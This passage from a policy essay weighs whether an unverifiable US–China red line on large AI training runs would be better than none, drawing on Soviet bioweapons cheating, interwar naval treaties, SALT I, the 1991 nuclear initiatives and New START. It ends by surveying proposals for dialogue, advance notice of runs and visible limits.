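His main evidence is that none of the people interviewed had heard of the American messages, and that neither the available Politburo papers nor any account of the 1971 decision mentions them. But the Politburo papers begin in 1986, and scientists in the programme would not normally have seen raw intelligence, so the messages could have mattered even though neither the papers nor the scientists mention them. Leitenberg also interviewed former Politburo staff and Foreign Ministry officials, who were better placed to know. The operation was probably not decisive, since Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had their own reasons to want the programme. It was still reckless while the two governments were moving towards a treaty, and it shows that a compliant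 state's own spies can create evidence that it is cheating.

### Cheating without a race

The first three premises of the argument fit this case well, but the later ones fit less well. The Soviet leadership approved its programme before signing the convention, so it did not sign in good faith and then defect out of fear. It may not have wanted mutual restraint at all. Zilinskas lists the chance of a secret technological surprise among its reasons, and the CISSM slides suggest that it saw the end of the American programme as an opportunity to gain an advantage. A state with those preferences is in a prisoner's dilemma, not a stag hunt.

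Premise 4 did not hold for the United States. The Reagan administration openly accused Moscow of violating the convention, and after 1989 Pasechnik's evidence left Washington with little doubt. The United States still did not restart its own programme. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a state that would rather fall behind than build stops suspicion from spreading, and the United States was such a state. American officials were willing to fall behind because they could deter a germ attack with nuclear weapons and thought that germ weapons would add little.

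Soviet distrust of the United States was real, but it explains the programme poorly on its own. It was nothing new in 1971, and the programme had been close to failure only a few years earlier. The new factor was genetic engineering, which offered biologists a way to catch up with the West and gave Smirnov an answer to officers who thought germ weapons useless. Smirnov and the biologists needed an American threat to make their case, and fear of the United States supplied one whether or not they believed in it. This ranking of causes depends on the inferences in the table, and evidence from the Soviet archives could overturn it.

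The low value of the weapons is the explanation least likely to apply to AI. Given how American officials talk about the stakes, it is hard to imagine them doing nothing if they became as sure of a secret Chinese training run as they were of Biopreparat. A forbidden training run might also finish in months, whereas the Soviet Union cheated for nearly two decades without stockpiling an engineered strain. And neither government has given up the activity a red line would ban, while Nixon had renounced biological weapons before the convention existed.

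The appeal of a new technology would be at least as strong in AI as it was in genetics. Institutional interests would probably work similarly, although AI companies can raise private money and depend less than Ovchinnikov did on promoting their science as a weapon. Distrust might have a stronger basis. Soviet officials had to imagine that American weapons work had moved into private companies and universities, whereas much advanced AI work already happens in private companies, so a suspicious official in Beijing could point to real laboratories.

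## Naval, missile and warhead limits with little or no inspection

The Soviet Union broke the biological weapons ban from the start, but great powers have kept some other limits for years without admitting inspectors. They limited battleships from 1922 to 1936, and long-range missiles and missile defences from 1972. In 1991 and 1992 they gave up most of their short-range nuclear warheads based on public statements. All three arrangements drew suspicion, some of it justified. Premise 5 implies that this suspicion should have destroyed them, so it matters why each one ended or faded.

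### Battleships in open shipyards

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. It limited capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), then the chief measure of military power. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. The five powers scrapped ships they were already building and, with a few exceptions, agreed to start no more for ten years. The 1930 London Naval Treaty extended this pause to the end of 1936.

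The treaties did not provide for inspectors, and Coe and Vaynman explain why the powers saw no need for them. A battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard where spies and journalists could watch. The British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns. In terms of the closed-deal condition, a state had almost no chance of finishing a secret battleship before its rivals noticed and responded.

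Interwar governments also tried and failed to agree on limits for armies and aircraft. France could expand its army quickly by calling up conscripts, and a factory that built airliners could switch to bombers. Allied inspectors had managed to police such limits in defeated Germany, but the victors would not accept inspectors at home. AI data centres are more like those aircraft factories than the shipyards, because they too can switch from civilian to military work.

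### Cheating by the ton

Spies could count ships but could not weigh them, and several governments took advantage of this.

| Ship | Declared weight | Actual weight | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gorizia*, Italian cruiser | 10,000 tons | about 11,700 tons | 17% |
| *Mogami*, Japanese cruiser | 8,500 tons | about 11,200 tons | 32% |
| *Bismarck*, German battleship | 35,000 tons | about 41,700 tons | 19% |

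Germany was not a party to the Washington and London treaties and had made its promises separately to Britain. Some of the excess weight came from bad engineering. The *Mogami*'s designers planned for about 9,500 tons, already more than Japan declared, and the finished ship was heavier still. Britain had an unusual chance to check the *Gorizia* in 1936, when damage forced it into the dockyard at Gibraltar, but Britain did not make a public issue of what it found.

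The Admiralty regarded small violations as marginal because a large excess would be obvious. If all four cruisers of the *Mogami* class were as overweight as the first, Japan gained about 10,800 tons, or 5 per cent of its cruiser allowance under the London treaty. The extra weight made the cruisers better but hardly changed the balance in the Pacific. Cheating on battleships could have mattered more. Japan had wanted 70 per cent of American strength and settled for 60, and a battle fleet 17 per cent over its limit would have made up the difference. The building holiday on battleships largely prevented this, since Japan had no new ones that could exceed the limits.

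Most of the competition moved to ships that the Washington treaty did not restrict in number. *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022), an essay from an American think tank sceptical of arms control, describes how Japan took the lead in heavy cruisers, which it meant as substitutes for battleships. The London treaty of 1930 then limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but exempted most warships of 600 tons or less. Japan loaded its small torpedo boats with so many weapons that one, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in 1934.

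Japan also hedged within the rules. The *Mogami* carried 6-inch guns, as the treaty required of its class, on mountings that a dockyard could replace with 8-inch ones. Japan fitted the larger guns after leaving the treaties.

### Why Japan left

The ratio angered much of the Japanese navy from the beginning. Its planners believed that an American fleet crossing the Pacific would need about one and a half times the defender's strength to win. If Japan had 70 per cent of American strength, the United States would have an advantage of 1.43 to 1, just short of that. At 60 per cent, the advantage would be 1.67 to 1. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, whom Costlow quotes, accepted the lower figure because Japan was certain to lose a shipbuilding race and the treaty would at least limit the Americans. Another admiral, Katō Kanji, reportedly wept and shouted that war with America had begun.

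In return for Japan accepting the ratio, the United States promised in the treaty not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific. *The Purposes of Arms Control* interprets the limits on battleships and bases as an attempt to make attack difficult for both sides. Many Japanese officers still saw the ratio as an insult. In November 1930 a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who had pushed the London treaty through against the navy's objections.

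Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. At a new conference in London it demanded equality with the United States and Britain, and it walked out in January 1936 when they refused. It did not ask for inspectors or base its case on foreign cheating. By then it had also conquered Manchuria and left the League of Nations. Its dissatisfaction with the ratio and these wider ambitions therefore explain the end of the naval treaties much better than distrust about compliance does. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) adds that the system was vulnerable because it covered neither every region nor every type of ship. Inspectors would not have fixed these gaps in coverage.

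Suspicion did drive one decision soon afterwards. The United States, Britain and France had kept the 35,000-ton limit among themselves, with a clause that let them exceed it if a country outside the agreement did. Early in 1938 they asked Japan whether it was building anything larger. Japan would not say, so they assumed it was and raised their own limit to 45,000 tons. This is the reaction that premise 5 describes, except that their suspicion was correct. Japan had begun the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, behind screens of rope matting. American intelligence did not learn the true size of its guns until after the war, so the Admiralty had probably been too confident about what an outsider could see.

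### Missile silos and satellites

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side two missile-defence sites, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors per site. An interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The United States had 1,054 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 1,618, counting those under construction. Separate ceilings covered missiles on submarines.

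The two agreements supported each other, because a state facing good defences would want more missiles to get through them. *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that the ABM Treaty appealed to Americans for different reasons. Some hoped it would lead to disarmament, others hoped it would create a stable balance, and others expected it to preserve an American advantage.

SALT I's negotiators chose to limit launchers because satellites could count them. A silo is large, takes many months to build and cannot move, whereas a warhead fits in a lorry. A similar American proposal to freeze the superpowers' missile forces had failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman attribute the different outcome to better satellites, which had made inspectors unnecessary by 1972. But SALT I did not limit the number of warheads. Both sides replaced the single warheads on their missiles with several that could hit separate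 targets, and within a decade each had thousands more warheads than in 1972.

In both agreements, each state promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means", the treaties' term for the satellites, sensors and intercepts a state used on its own to check compliance. Each also promised not to impede them through deliberate concealment. This second promise gave analysts something to look for, because hiding even a permitted silo would be a violation. States could make a similar promise for AI by agreeing not to put data centres underground or disguise their cooling equipment.

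### A place to complain

A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, met privately to discuss complaints. In 1973 American satellites detected Soviet silos of an unfamiliar design, which would have broken the freeze if they held missiles. Soviet representatives said the silos were protected control posts. The United States dropped the charge only after further intelligence supported this explanation. The Soviet Union complained about shelters that American crews had put over missile silos during construction, and the United States later changed its practice. In 1976 Soviet officials admitted that they were late in dismantling some old launchers and agreed to a new deadline.

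These exchanges worked partly because each side could check the other's answers against new photographs. A commission for AI would have less evidence for checking answers, because photographs of a data centre would not show what its chips were computing.

The commission had less success with a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outwards, because one deep inside the country could help guide a nationwide defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory. The United States did not identify it in satellite images until 1983, some years after construction began. Soviet officials said it would track objects in space, which the treaty permitted. The Soviet Union also accused the United States of breaking the same rules with new radars in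 Greenland and Britain.

Washington was right that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation, but some Americans probably exaggerated its purpose when they feared that it was part of a secret nationwide missile defence. According to later Soviet accounts, the planners wanted to close a gap in their warning network and chose Siberia because building in the far north would have cost more. Moscow let American congressmen visit the unfinished site in 1987, admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar, which had never operated.

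Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that the United States did not leave the ABM Treaty over Krasnoyarsk, and that it negotiated new treaties while the dispute was still open. They make a similar claim about SALT II, a 1979 agreement that the US Senate never approved, but that record is less reassuring. Both sides had informally kept to the SALT limits after the interim agreement expired in 1977. In May 1986 President Reagan announced that the United States would no longer do so, citing Soviet violations, and that November it exceeded one of the limits by equipping another bomber with cruise missiles. Suspicion of cheating did help end that restraint, but no surge in building followed, and the two governments signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles the next year.

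The ABM Treaty lasted until June 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences against countries such as North Korea. Like Japan in 1936, the United States had decided that the limit no longer suited it. It had not caught Moscow in a new violation.

### Parallel promises, 1991 and 1992

After hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, American officials worried about who would control thousands of small nuclear weapons spread across the disintegrating Soviet Union. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range ground-based missiles. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from ships and attack submarines. He invited Moscow to do the same, and Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January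 1992.

These Presidential Nuclear Initiatives had no treaty text, inspectors or agreed exchange of data, so Bush could act at once. The treaty on long-range weapons he had signed that July had taken nine years to negotiate. He also gave up little that he wanted to keep. American nuclear shells in West Germany had been meant to stop an invasion by the Warsaw Pact, which had since dissolved, and many would have landed on German soil.

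The United States had taken the weapons off its ships by mid-1992, and it destroyed the last of its nuclear artillery shells in 2003. Russia brought the Soviet short-range warheads in the other republics back to its territory by May 1992, but much less is known about what it did with them. Western estimates of the Soviet stockpile in 1991 range from about 12,000 to 22,000 short-range warheads, and recent estimates for Russia are between 1,000 and 2,000. If those figures are roughly right, the stockpile shrank by 83 to 95 per cent. Some of that reduction would have happened anyway, because Soviet warheads aged quickly and Russia was short of money to replace them.

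In 2004 a US State Department official said Russia had not fully kept its promises, particularly on weapons for its ground forces. Moscow denied this and described the promises as gestures of goodwill, not obligations. American officials have repeated the charge since, but without inspectors or an agreed starting figure, neither side can prove its case. In 2023 Russia said it had moved short-range warheads to Belarus, partly reversing the 1992 withdrawal. The United States has begun developing a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines. Nobody has formally ended the initiatives, but neither government now seems to feel strongly bound by them.

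### What the agreements had in common

Five conditions recur in these cases, though only one of them clearly held in all three.

| Condition | Naval treaties | 1972 agreements | 1991–92 initiatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders could see the limited objects | Yes, but not their exact weight | Yes | No |
| Breaking out took a long time | Yes | Yes | No, for warheads kept in storage |
| Modest cheating gained little | Yes | Yes | Yes |
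| The parties had a regular place to complain | No | Yes | No |
| Each side wanted the restraint anyway | For a time | Partly | Largely |

The initiatives are the most useful case for judging which conditions matter. Monitoring was close to useless because a warhead is small, and a state that secretly keeps one can return it to its forces within days. Both sides still made large cuts, because a few hundred hidden artillery shells would not have changed the balance between states with thousands of long-range warheads. Visibility and slow breakout seem to matter mainly when cheating would give a state an advantage.

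An AI red line would lack most of these conditions if premise 4 is right and a large data centre can finish a forbidden run overnight. The two governments might still create a commission, and each might want restraint for fear of losing control of its own system. The 1991 initiatives suggest that each side's own wish for restraint would help more than a commission, although neither side thought at the time that the other could gain anything important by cheating.

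The record is also biased towards success. Governments rarely sign an unmonitored agreement when they expect cheating to ruin them, so most of the agreements available for study were signed when the danger was tolerable. Their survival is weak evidence that a promise would hold under the conditions of premise 4.

### When rivals settle for little monitoring

Vaynman has since tried to explain why some arms agreements provide for inspectors while others include hardly any monitoring. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, making them only slightly more common than wars between states. The book argues that agreements become more likely when a rival's domestic politics are unsettled, because observers are then less sure what the rival wants.

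Vaynman describes two routes to an agreement. States that have trusted each other can rely on informal restraint. If they become less sure of each other, they write a formal agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. Vaynman calls this "hedging", which here does not mean building weapons in secret. States that expect each other to cheat sign nothing. If they become less sure that the other will cheat, they may risk an agreement, but only with intensive monitoring. Vaynman's example of "risking" is the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Reagan's officials were still arguing over it in September 1987 because they could not tell whether the new Soviet leaders were serious, and Soviet advisers were studying how the Iran–Contra scandal had affected Reagan.

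An example with invented numbers shows how both routes can arise. Suppose a state gains 1 from an agreement if its rival complies and loses 4 if the rival cheats undetected. Light monitoring halves that loss but reduces the state's payoff by 0.05. Intensive monitoring removes the loss but reduces the payoff by 0.45, mostly because it exposes secrets. Having no agreement is worth 0.

| Chance that the rival will cheat | No monitoring | Light monitoring | Intensive monitoring | Best choice |
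|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.54 | Informal restraint |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.45 | Light monitoring |
| 50% | −1.50 | −0.55 | 0.05 | Intensive monitoring |
| 90% | −3.50 | −1.75 | −0.35 | No agreement |

A rise in suspicion from 1 to 10 per cent leads to a lightly monitored agreement, and a fall from 90 to 50 per cent leads to an intensively monitored one. Light monitoring suits fewer cases when the stakes are higher. If the harm from undetected cheating is 40 instead of 4, a state needs intensive monitoring at 10 per cent suspicion, and light monitoring is the best choice at 1 per cent.

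The theory fits the older cases unevenly. In 1991 the Soviet Union was in turmoil and on good terms with the United States, so it is unsurprising that informal promises were enough. In 1972 the superpowers distrusted each other deeply but still signed limits without inspectors, because satellites let each side monitor the other closely with or without the other's consent.

Washington and Beijing currently distrust each other a great deal, and neither can identify a training run by satellite. Vaynman's account therefore implies that they are more likely to sign nothing than an unmonitored red line. A change of leadership or a political crisis in either country might make an agreement possible, but the other side would then want intensive monitoring. The exceptions would be unmonitored promises that each government expects the other to want to keep, such as the one on human control of nuclear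 weapons.

### The sceptics' reading

Costlow, a critic of arms control, argues from the same history that treaties mostly confirm decisions that states have already made. Britain had been cutting its naval budget since 1919 on the assumption that it would fight no great war for ten years. Katō Tomosaburō knew that Japan could not afford the fleet he had planned and wanted an excuse to scrap it. This argument largely agrees with the finding that agreements last when each side wants the restraint anyway, but it makes the treaties look less useful.

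Costlow also blames the naval treaties for weakening the democracies. Britain and the United States did not always build up to their treaty limits, partly because politicians expected further cuts. Japan came to see a temporary advantage, and a Japanese government paper of September 1941 warned that American naval strength would overtake Japan's after the following autumn. This argument is hard to reconcile with Costlow's first claim, because a treaty that merely confirmed existing policy can't have done much to cause what followed. The Depression and a widespread dislike of war would have kept naval budgets low even without the treaties.

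*Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026), a study from the same think tank, argues more broadly that the United States keeps even to the "spirit" of agreements while its adversaries ignore them when convenient and use them to hold back American programmes. Krasnoyarsk and the overweight cruisers support part of this argument. Dodge cites the growth of the Soviet arsenal after 1972, but that year's agreements did not limit warheads, and the United States began fitting several to each missile before the Soviet Union did. Much of that growth was therefore neither cheating nor one-sided.

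Dodge also notes that the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty did not start a new race, because the United States and Russia agreed to cut their long-range warheads in the same year. That is a fair point against predictions of an immediate race, but the longer record is more mixed. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to American missile defences.

If the sceptics are right, their evidence counts against premise 5 as well as against arms control. They argue that the United States responded too slowly to real violations and to a rival's lawful building, whereas under premise 5, governments would overreact to innocent signs. A historian quoted by Costlow says American naval building lagged behind Japan's between 1921 and 1938. An unverifiable red line could fail in the same way, with one state complying while the other pulls ahead, which would be serious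 but would not be an accidental arms race.

### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Signed in 2010, it allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and provided for on-site inspections. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the main limits.

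The agreement was designed to rely on inspectors, but it operated without them for almost six years. Confidence declined but did not collapse. In its report for 2024, the State Department could not certify that Russia was complying, and said that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. The United States did not respond by exceeding the limit itself.

Putin offered to keep the limits for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. According to Kommersant, the United States was not interested because it did not want to limit its arsenal while China was expanding its own, and it would consider a new agreement only if China joined. The limits therefore lapsed mainly because they no longer suited one party, as happened with the naval treaties and the ABM Treaty.

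It is unclear whether anything informal replaced New START's limits. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. According to Kommersant, there is no treaty, no tacit understanding and no negotiations. The older agreements that remain, such as one from 1971 on preventing accidental nuclear war, deal with misunderstandings and set no limits on weapons.

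Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said in September that US-Russia arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Russia also wants the British and French arsenals taken into account, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* ("Russia warns of a dangerous gap"). France plans to enlarge its arsenal and has stopped publishing its size.

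Trump wants a cap on warheads that covers the United States, Russia and China, and said that Xi had given him "a very positive response". Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026) notes that Beijing has been unenthusiastic about the idea in the past. The Pentagon estimates that China has more than 600 operational warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. An equal cap would allow China to build far more than it has, while a cap at present levels would hold it in third place, much as the Washington treaty held Japan.

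In May 2026, China and Russia jointly criticised Washington for letting the treaty lapse and for planning the "Golden Dome" missile defence, according to GDN Online. At the three-way summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the countries were "uniquely positioned" to discuss reducing the number of nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit*, 2026). The declaration published by Xinhua promises talks but sets no ceiling on warheads and does not mention verification.

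## Whether an unverifiable red line is worse than none

The United States and China would distrust each other and might race to build more powerful AI even without a red line. An unverifiable red line could therefore fail and leave them no worse off than before. It would do net harm only if it made the rivalry worse in some way that outweighed any good it did while it lasted.

Whether an unverifiable red line is better than none depends on how much it reduces the chance that both states build the forbidden model and how much it raises the chance that only one does. A rough calculation illustrates this. In the stag hunt described earlier, each state loses 2 if both build and 11 if only its rival does. Suppose that without an agreement there is a 70 per cent chance that both build and a 30 per cent chance that neither does, so the United States' expected loss is 1.4. A red line might cut the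 chance that both build to 40 per cent, but it might also create some chance, *x*, that China builds in secret while the United States complies. The expected loss is then 0.8 + 11*x*, so the red line is better than none if *x* is below about 5.5 per cent.

| Chance of a race under the red line | Loss if both build after a failed promise | Loss if only the rival builds | Red line is worth having if *x* is below |
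|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 | 11 | 5.5% |
| 60% | 2 | 11 | 1.8% |
| 40% | 3 | 11 | 1.8% |
| 40% | 2 | 101 | 0.6% |

These numbers are invented, and they favor having no agreement because they exclude the possibility that, without one, a state could hold back on its own and fall behind. But in every row, the red line makes a race less likely and can still leave the United States worse off. If falling behind is as harmful as premise 4 claims, one-sided cheating is therefore a greater danger than an accidental arms race.

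### How the promise could do harm

Developers in both countries now announce their strongest models, but they would keep a forbidden training run secret. How much that matters depends on whether open racing is safer than hidden racing. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes opposing views on this. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period of uncertainty about what rival states can do, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety. On Kreps's view, driving the work into secret facilities would be a serious drawback.

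Secrecy also limits what a cheater gains, which is a reason to expect less cheating. A company cannot sell an AI model that it has to keep secret. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) includes this limit in its model of a technology race, where a state that researches in secret gets no benefit from its discoveries until it reveals them. An intelligence agency could still use a hidden AI model, so this limit would deter companies more than governments.

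A promise could also lead the two rivals to accuse each other of breaking it. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the United States accuses Russia and North Korea of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, and that Russia accuses the United States over laboratories in Ukraine. The convention has no inspectors who could settle these charges. But no member has ever withdrawn from it, and Washington and Beijing already accuse each other of theft and hidden backdoors without any AI agreement. The promise would give them another grievance, though this one would be more useful to an official who wants an excuse to build.

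Lastly, the red line might restrain only the more law-abiding state. Finke assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. That gives a government whose journalists or staff would probably expose a violation much more reason to comply than one that expects to hide it. The compliant state could limit its losses to a cheater by hedging within the rules, but then premise 5 would apply again.

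### How it could help

To agree on a red line, each government would have to explain what it fears in enough detail to write a rule. The understanding on military AI that Bessent described is uncertain in scope, which suggests that drafting a rule might clear up a lot. But the two sides could learn much of this from talks without promising anything, and each might name only the fears that suited its bargaining position.

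A written rule would also give officials and staff a standard to cite. An adviser who opposed a secret training run could argue that it would break the country's promise, and an engineer ordered to work on it would know that the order was forbidden. Biopreparat gives reason to doubt that this would restrain them, since its staff helped violate a published treaty for years before one of them brought good evidence to the West. If staff can speak more freely in one country than in the other, the rule will also restrain the two governments unequally.

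A weak agreement can sometimes become a strong one. The countries that signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in 1985 promised research but no specific cuts in emissions, and the Montreal Protocol set binding limits two years later. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, are still arguing about verification after half a century. Finke points out that ozone loss was slow and fairly steady, while AI is developing quickly, so an AI agreement would have less time to strengthen. Finke would therefore impose limits from the start.

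Several of these effects would probably occur without an agreement, since the two governments can already accuse each other and can learn each other's fears by talking. An agreement would mainly add restraint on a government that takes it seriously, which would be valuable if both did and dangerous if only one did.

### What analysts want Washington and Beijing to do

MacCarthy and Schonander propose that the two governments exchange technical practices without making commitments. The short agenda would cover AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons of mass destruction, and unreliable models that could cause disasters in critical infrastructure. Experts would compare how they test models before release and how they keep them within safe environments. The talks would exclude export controls and Chinese access to American models. The United States would also avoid pressing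 China to restrict its open-source models, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold it back. Red lines might come later, once these exchanges had rebuilt some trust.

This removes premise 1, because neither side can break a promise it has not made. The fear of coming second remains, and so does any race it causes. The official dialogue seems closest to this approach. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

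MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Each government would adopt tests or limits for its own reasons, whether or not the other did the same. This suits precautions that both want anyway, such as human control of nuclear weapons. It is less useful in a stag hunt, where each state's restraint depends on the other's.

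Paul Triolo thinks the dialogue could set up a crisis mechanism with red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is more than the next phase can deliver. Most of these red lines concern what people do with a model after training. Premise 2 is weaker for a cyberattack than for a training run because a cyberattack has a victim who may notice it, though the victim may not know who was responsible.

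A crisis mechanism would also have to handle very different events. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has good reason to explain an accident before its rival mistakes it for an attack, but one that planned an attack would lie or say nothing. Triolo told VOA that the channel could stay useful in tense periods but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

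Chris McGuire wants the talks to aim for agreements that put some constraints on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. He would also tighten export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible, which he thinks need not prevent cooperation on safety. Beijing may disagree, since Washington would be restricting its supply of chips while asking it to limit its AI. McGuire says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes talks harder. Constraints on both sides would be the kind of promise premise 1 describes, so they would need verification or some other protection against the spiral.

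Liu Chong heads a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. He doubts that anyone can fix a clear line between safe and dangerous AI while the technology changes so fast. Choi (최), citing the South China Morning Post in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* ("China proposes a common language of AI risk to the US"), reports that Liu proposes that the two countries instead adjust their response as the risk rises or falls, using shared definitions. They would have to agree on how much autonomy is dangerous, which model behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training. Neither would have to share its core technology or model parameters.

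Graded responses might weaken premise 5. If a worrying sign led first to questions and extra precautions, neither government would have to choose at once between ignoring it and declaring the agreement over. But someone still has to decide how dangerous a model is, and each government would know far more about its own models than about its rival's. The point at which training must stop would also be a red line, with the same verification problem. Liu Chong wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks because many of their best models are closed. Washington might see that request as one-sided.

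Li Yan (李), another CICIR director, is more open to fixed limits. In *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？* ("The China–US AI contest: why set safety red lines?"), Li favours a multilateral framework that could cap the intensity of competition or draw red lines for it. Li also wants limits on military uses, open crisis channels, notification of major incidents, and joint exercises on extreme scenarios. Li says healthy competition also excludes cutting off a rival's supply chain, so American export controls would presumably have to change. That puts Li at odds with McGuire, even though both are willing to discuss constraints.

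Supporters of a verified halt, such as Scher and colleagues, want much more than any of these analysts. Their draft treaty bans large training runs, and Finke lists the conditions they suggest for lifting the ban: a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligent AI work, strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models, and a single, globally monitored development project. The treaty would make premises 2 and 3 false if both governments accepted the inspections and the inspections worked. But the necessary access and some of the technology are not yet available, so waiting for full verification would leave training runs unlimited in the meantime.

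### Advance notice of large runs

Governments that wanted a red line before full verification was ready could still reduce suspicion, for example by announcing large permitted runs in advance. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, which made it less likely that either would mistake a test for an attack. For AI, a government could announce the place, start date and approximate size of any permitted run close to the limit. Analysts who saw a data centre drawing full power could then check whether it matched an announced run.

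Notice would reduce false accusations more than it would help detect cheating. In the earlier example, monitors catch half of all cheating. If notice explained enough harmless activity to cut their false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 per cent, an alarm would raise an initial suspicion of 10 per cent to about 85 per cent, instead of 53. A year without an alarm would lower it to about 5.3 per cent, only slightly below the 5.5 per cent without notice.

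Fewer false alarms would weaken premise 5. Premise 2 would still hold, because a cheater could leave the forbidden run off the list or describe it as permitted. Even this arrangement might be difficult, because the list would reveal targets (premise 3). As with incidents, companies would first have to report to their own governments. The channel that Washington and Beijing are now setting up is for incidents, so they would have to extend it to cover training runs.

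### Limits that outsiders can see

Another approach is to limit something that is easy to observe, as the 1972 negotiators did with missile launchers. An AI agreement could cap the size of data centres, or set the compute threshold so high that only an industrial site could exceed it. This would weaken premise 2, and premise 3 would matter less because each side could learn more without entering the other's buildings.

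Kreps and colleagues summarise a more ambitious version by Vaynman and Volpe, who would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI instead of trying to control AI as a whole. Leading states and companies would form a "cartel" to enforce standards such as distinct hardware, verifiable watermarks or particular safety protocols. Companies might join because governments would pay more for approved systems, or because they would otherwise lose access to valuable markets. Vaynman and Volpe think even rival members share an interest in keeping military AI possible to monitor.

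The risk is that limits on visible activity will leave the dangerous activity unrestricted. Warheads multiplied under the 1972 launcher limits, and Finke expects AI to keep improving under a compute threshold. A rule against dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself or carry out cyberattacks on its own, would more directly address what governments fear. But nobody has yet defined such abilities in a way that a determined developer could not get around.

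Visible standards would also work best on states that follow them, because an army could run secret military software on civilian-looking hardware and its rivals would see only the systems it chose to mark. Premise 4 would still hold wherever a hidden system, either below the limit or outside the standard, could give one side a decisive lead.

### Sharing knowledge

Stafford and Trager try to weaken premise 4 by making cheating less rewarding. In their proposed bargain, the leading state shares some of its technology and the laggard stops pursuing the most dangerous kind. Their article is a preliminary draft, and its results come partly from proofs and partly from numerical calculations.

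In each period of the model, a state can pay to do research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery could be "transformative AI", which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage. Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the bargain, both go back to acting as they would have without it, which often means a race.

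In one example, a state that does research makes a discovery in 40 per cent of periods, and each discovery has a one-in-ten chance of being transformative. A leader researching alone would need 25 periods on average to make a transformative discovery. The bargain works only when the two states are one particular distance apart.

| Discoveries by which the leader is ahead | Leader | Laggard | Outcome |
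|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Willing to share | Prefers to race | Race |
| 2 | Willing to share | Willing to hold back | Agreement |
| 3 or more | Prefers to keep its discoveries | Willing to hold back | Race |

A laggard close behind the leader will not give up because it has a good chance of overtaking, and the leader will not share anything with a distant laggard because it poses too little threat. Higher stakes can help because a leader with more to lose will share across a wider gap. When Stafford and Trager lowered the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 in their model, the leader refused to share at any distance. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, but the model measures the gap in discoveries rather than months, so it is unclear whether that is the right distance.

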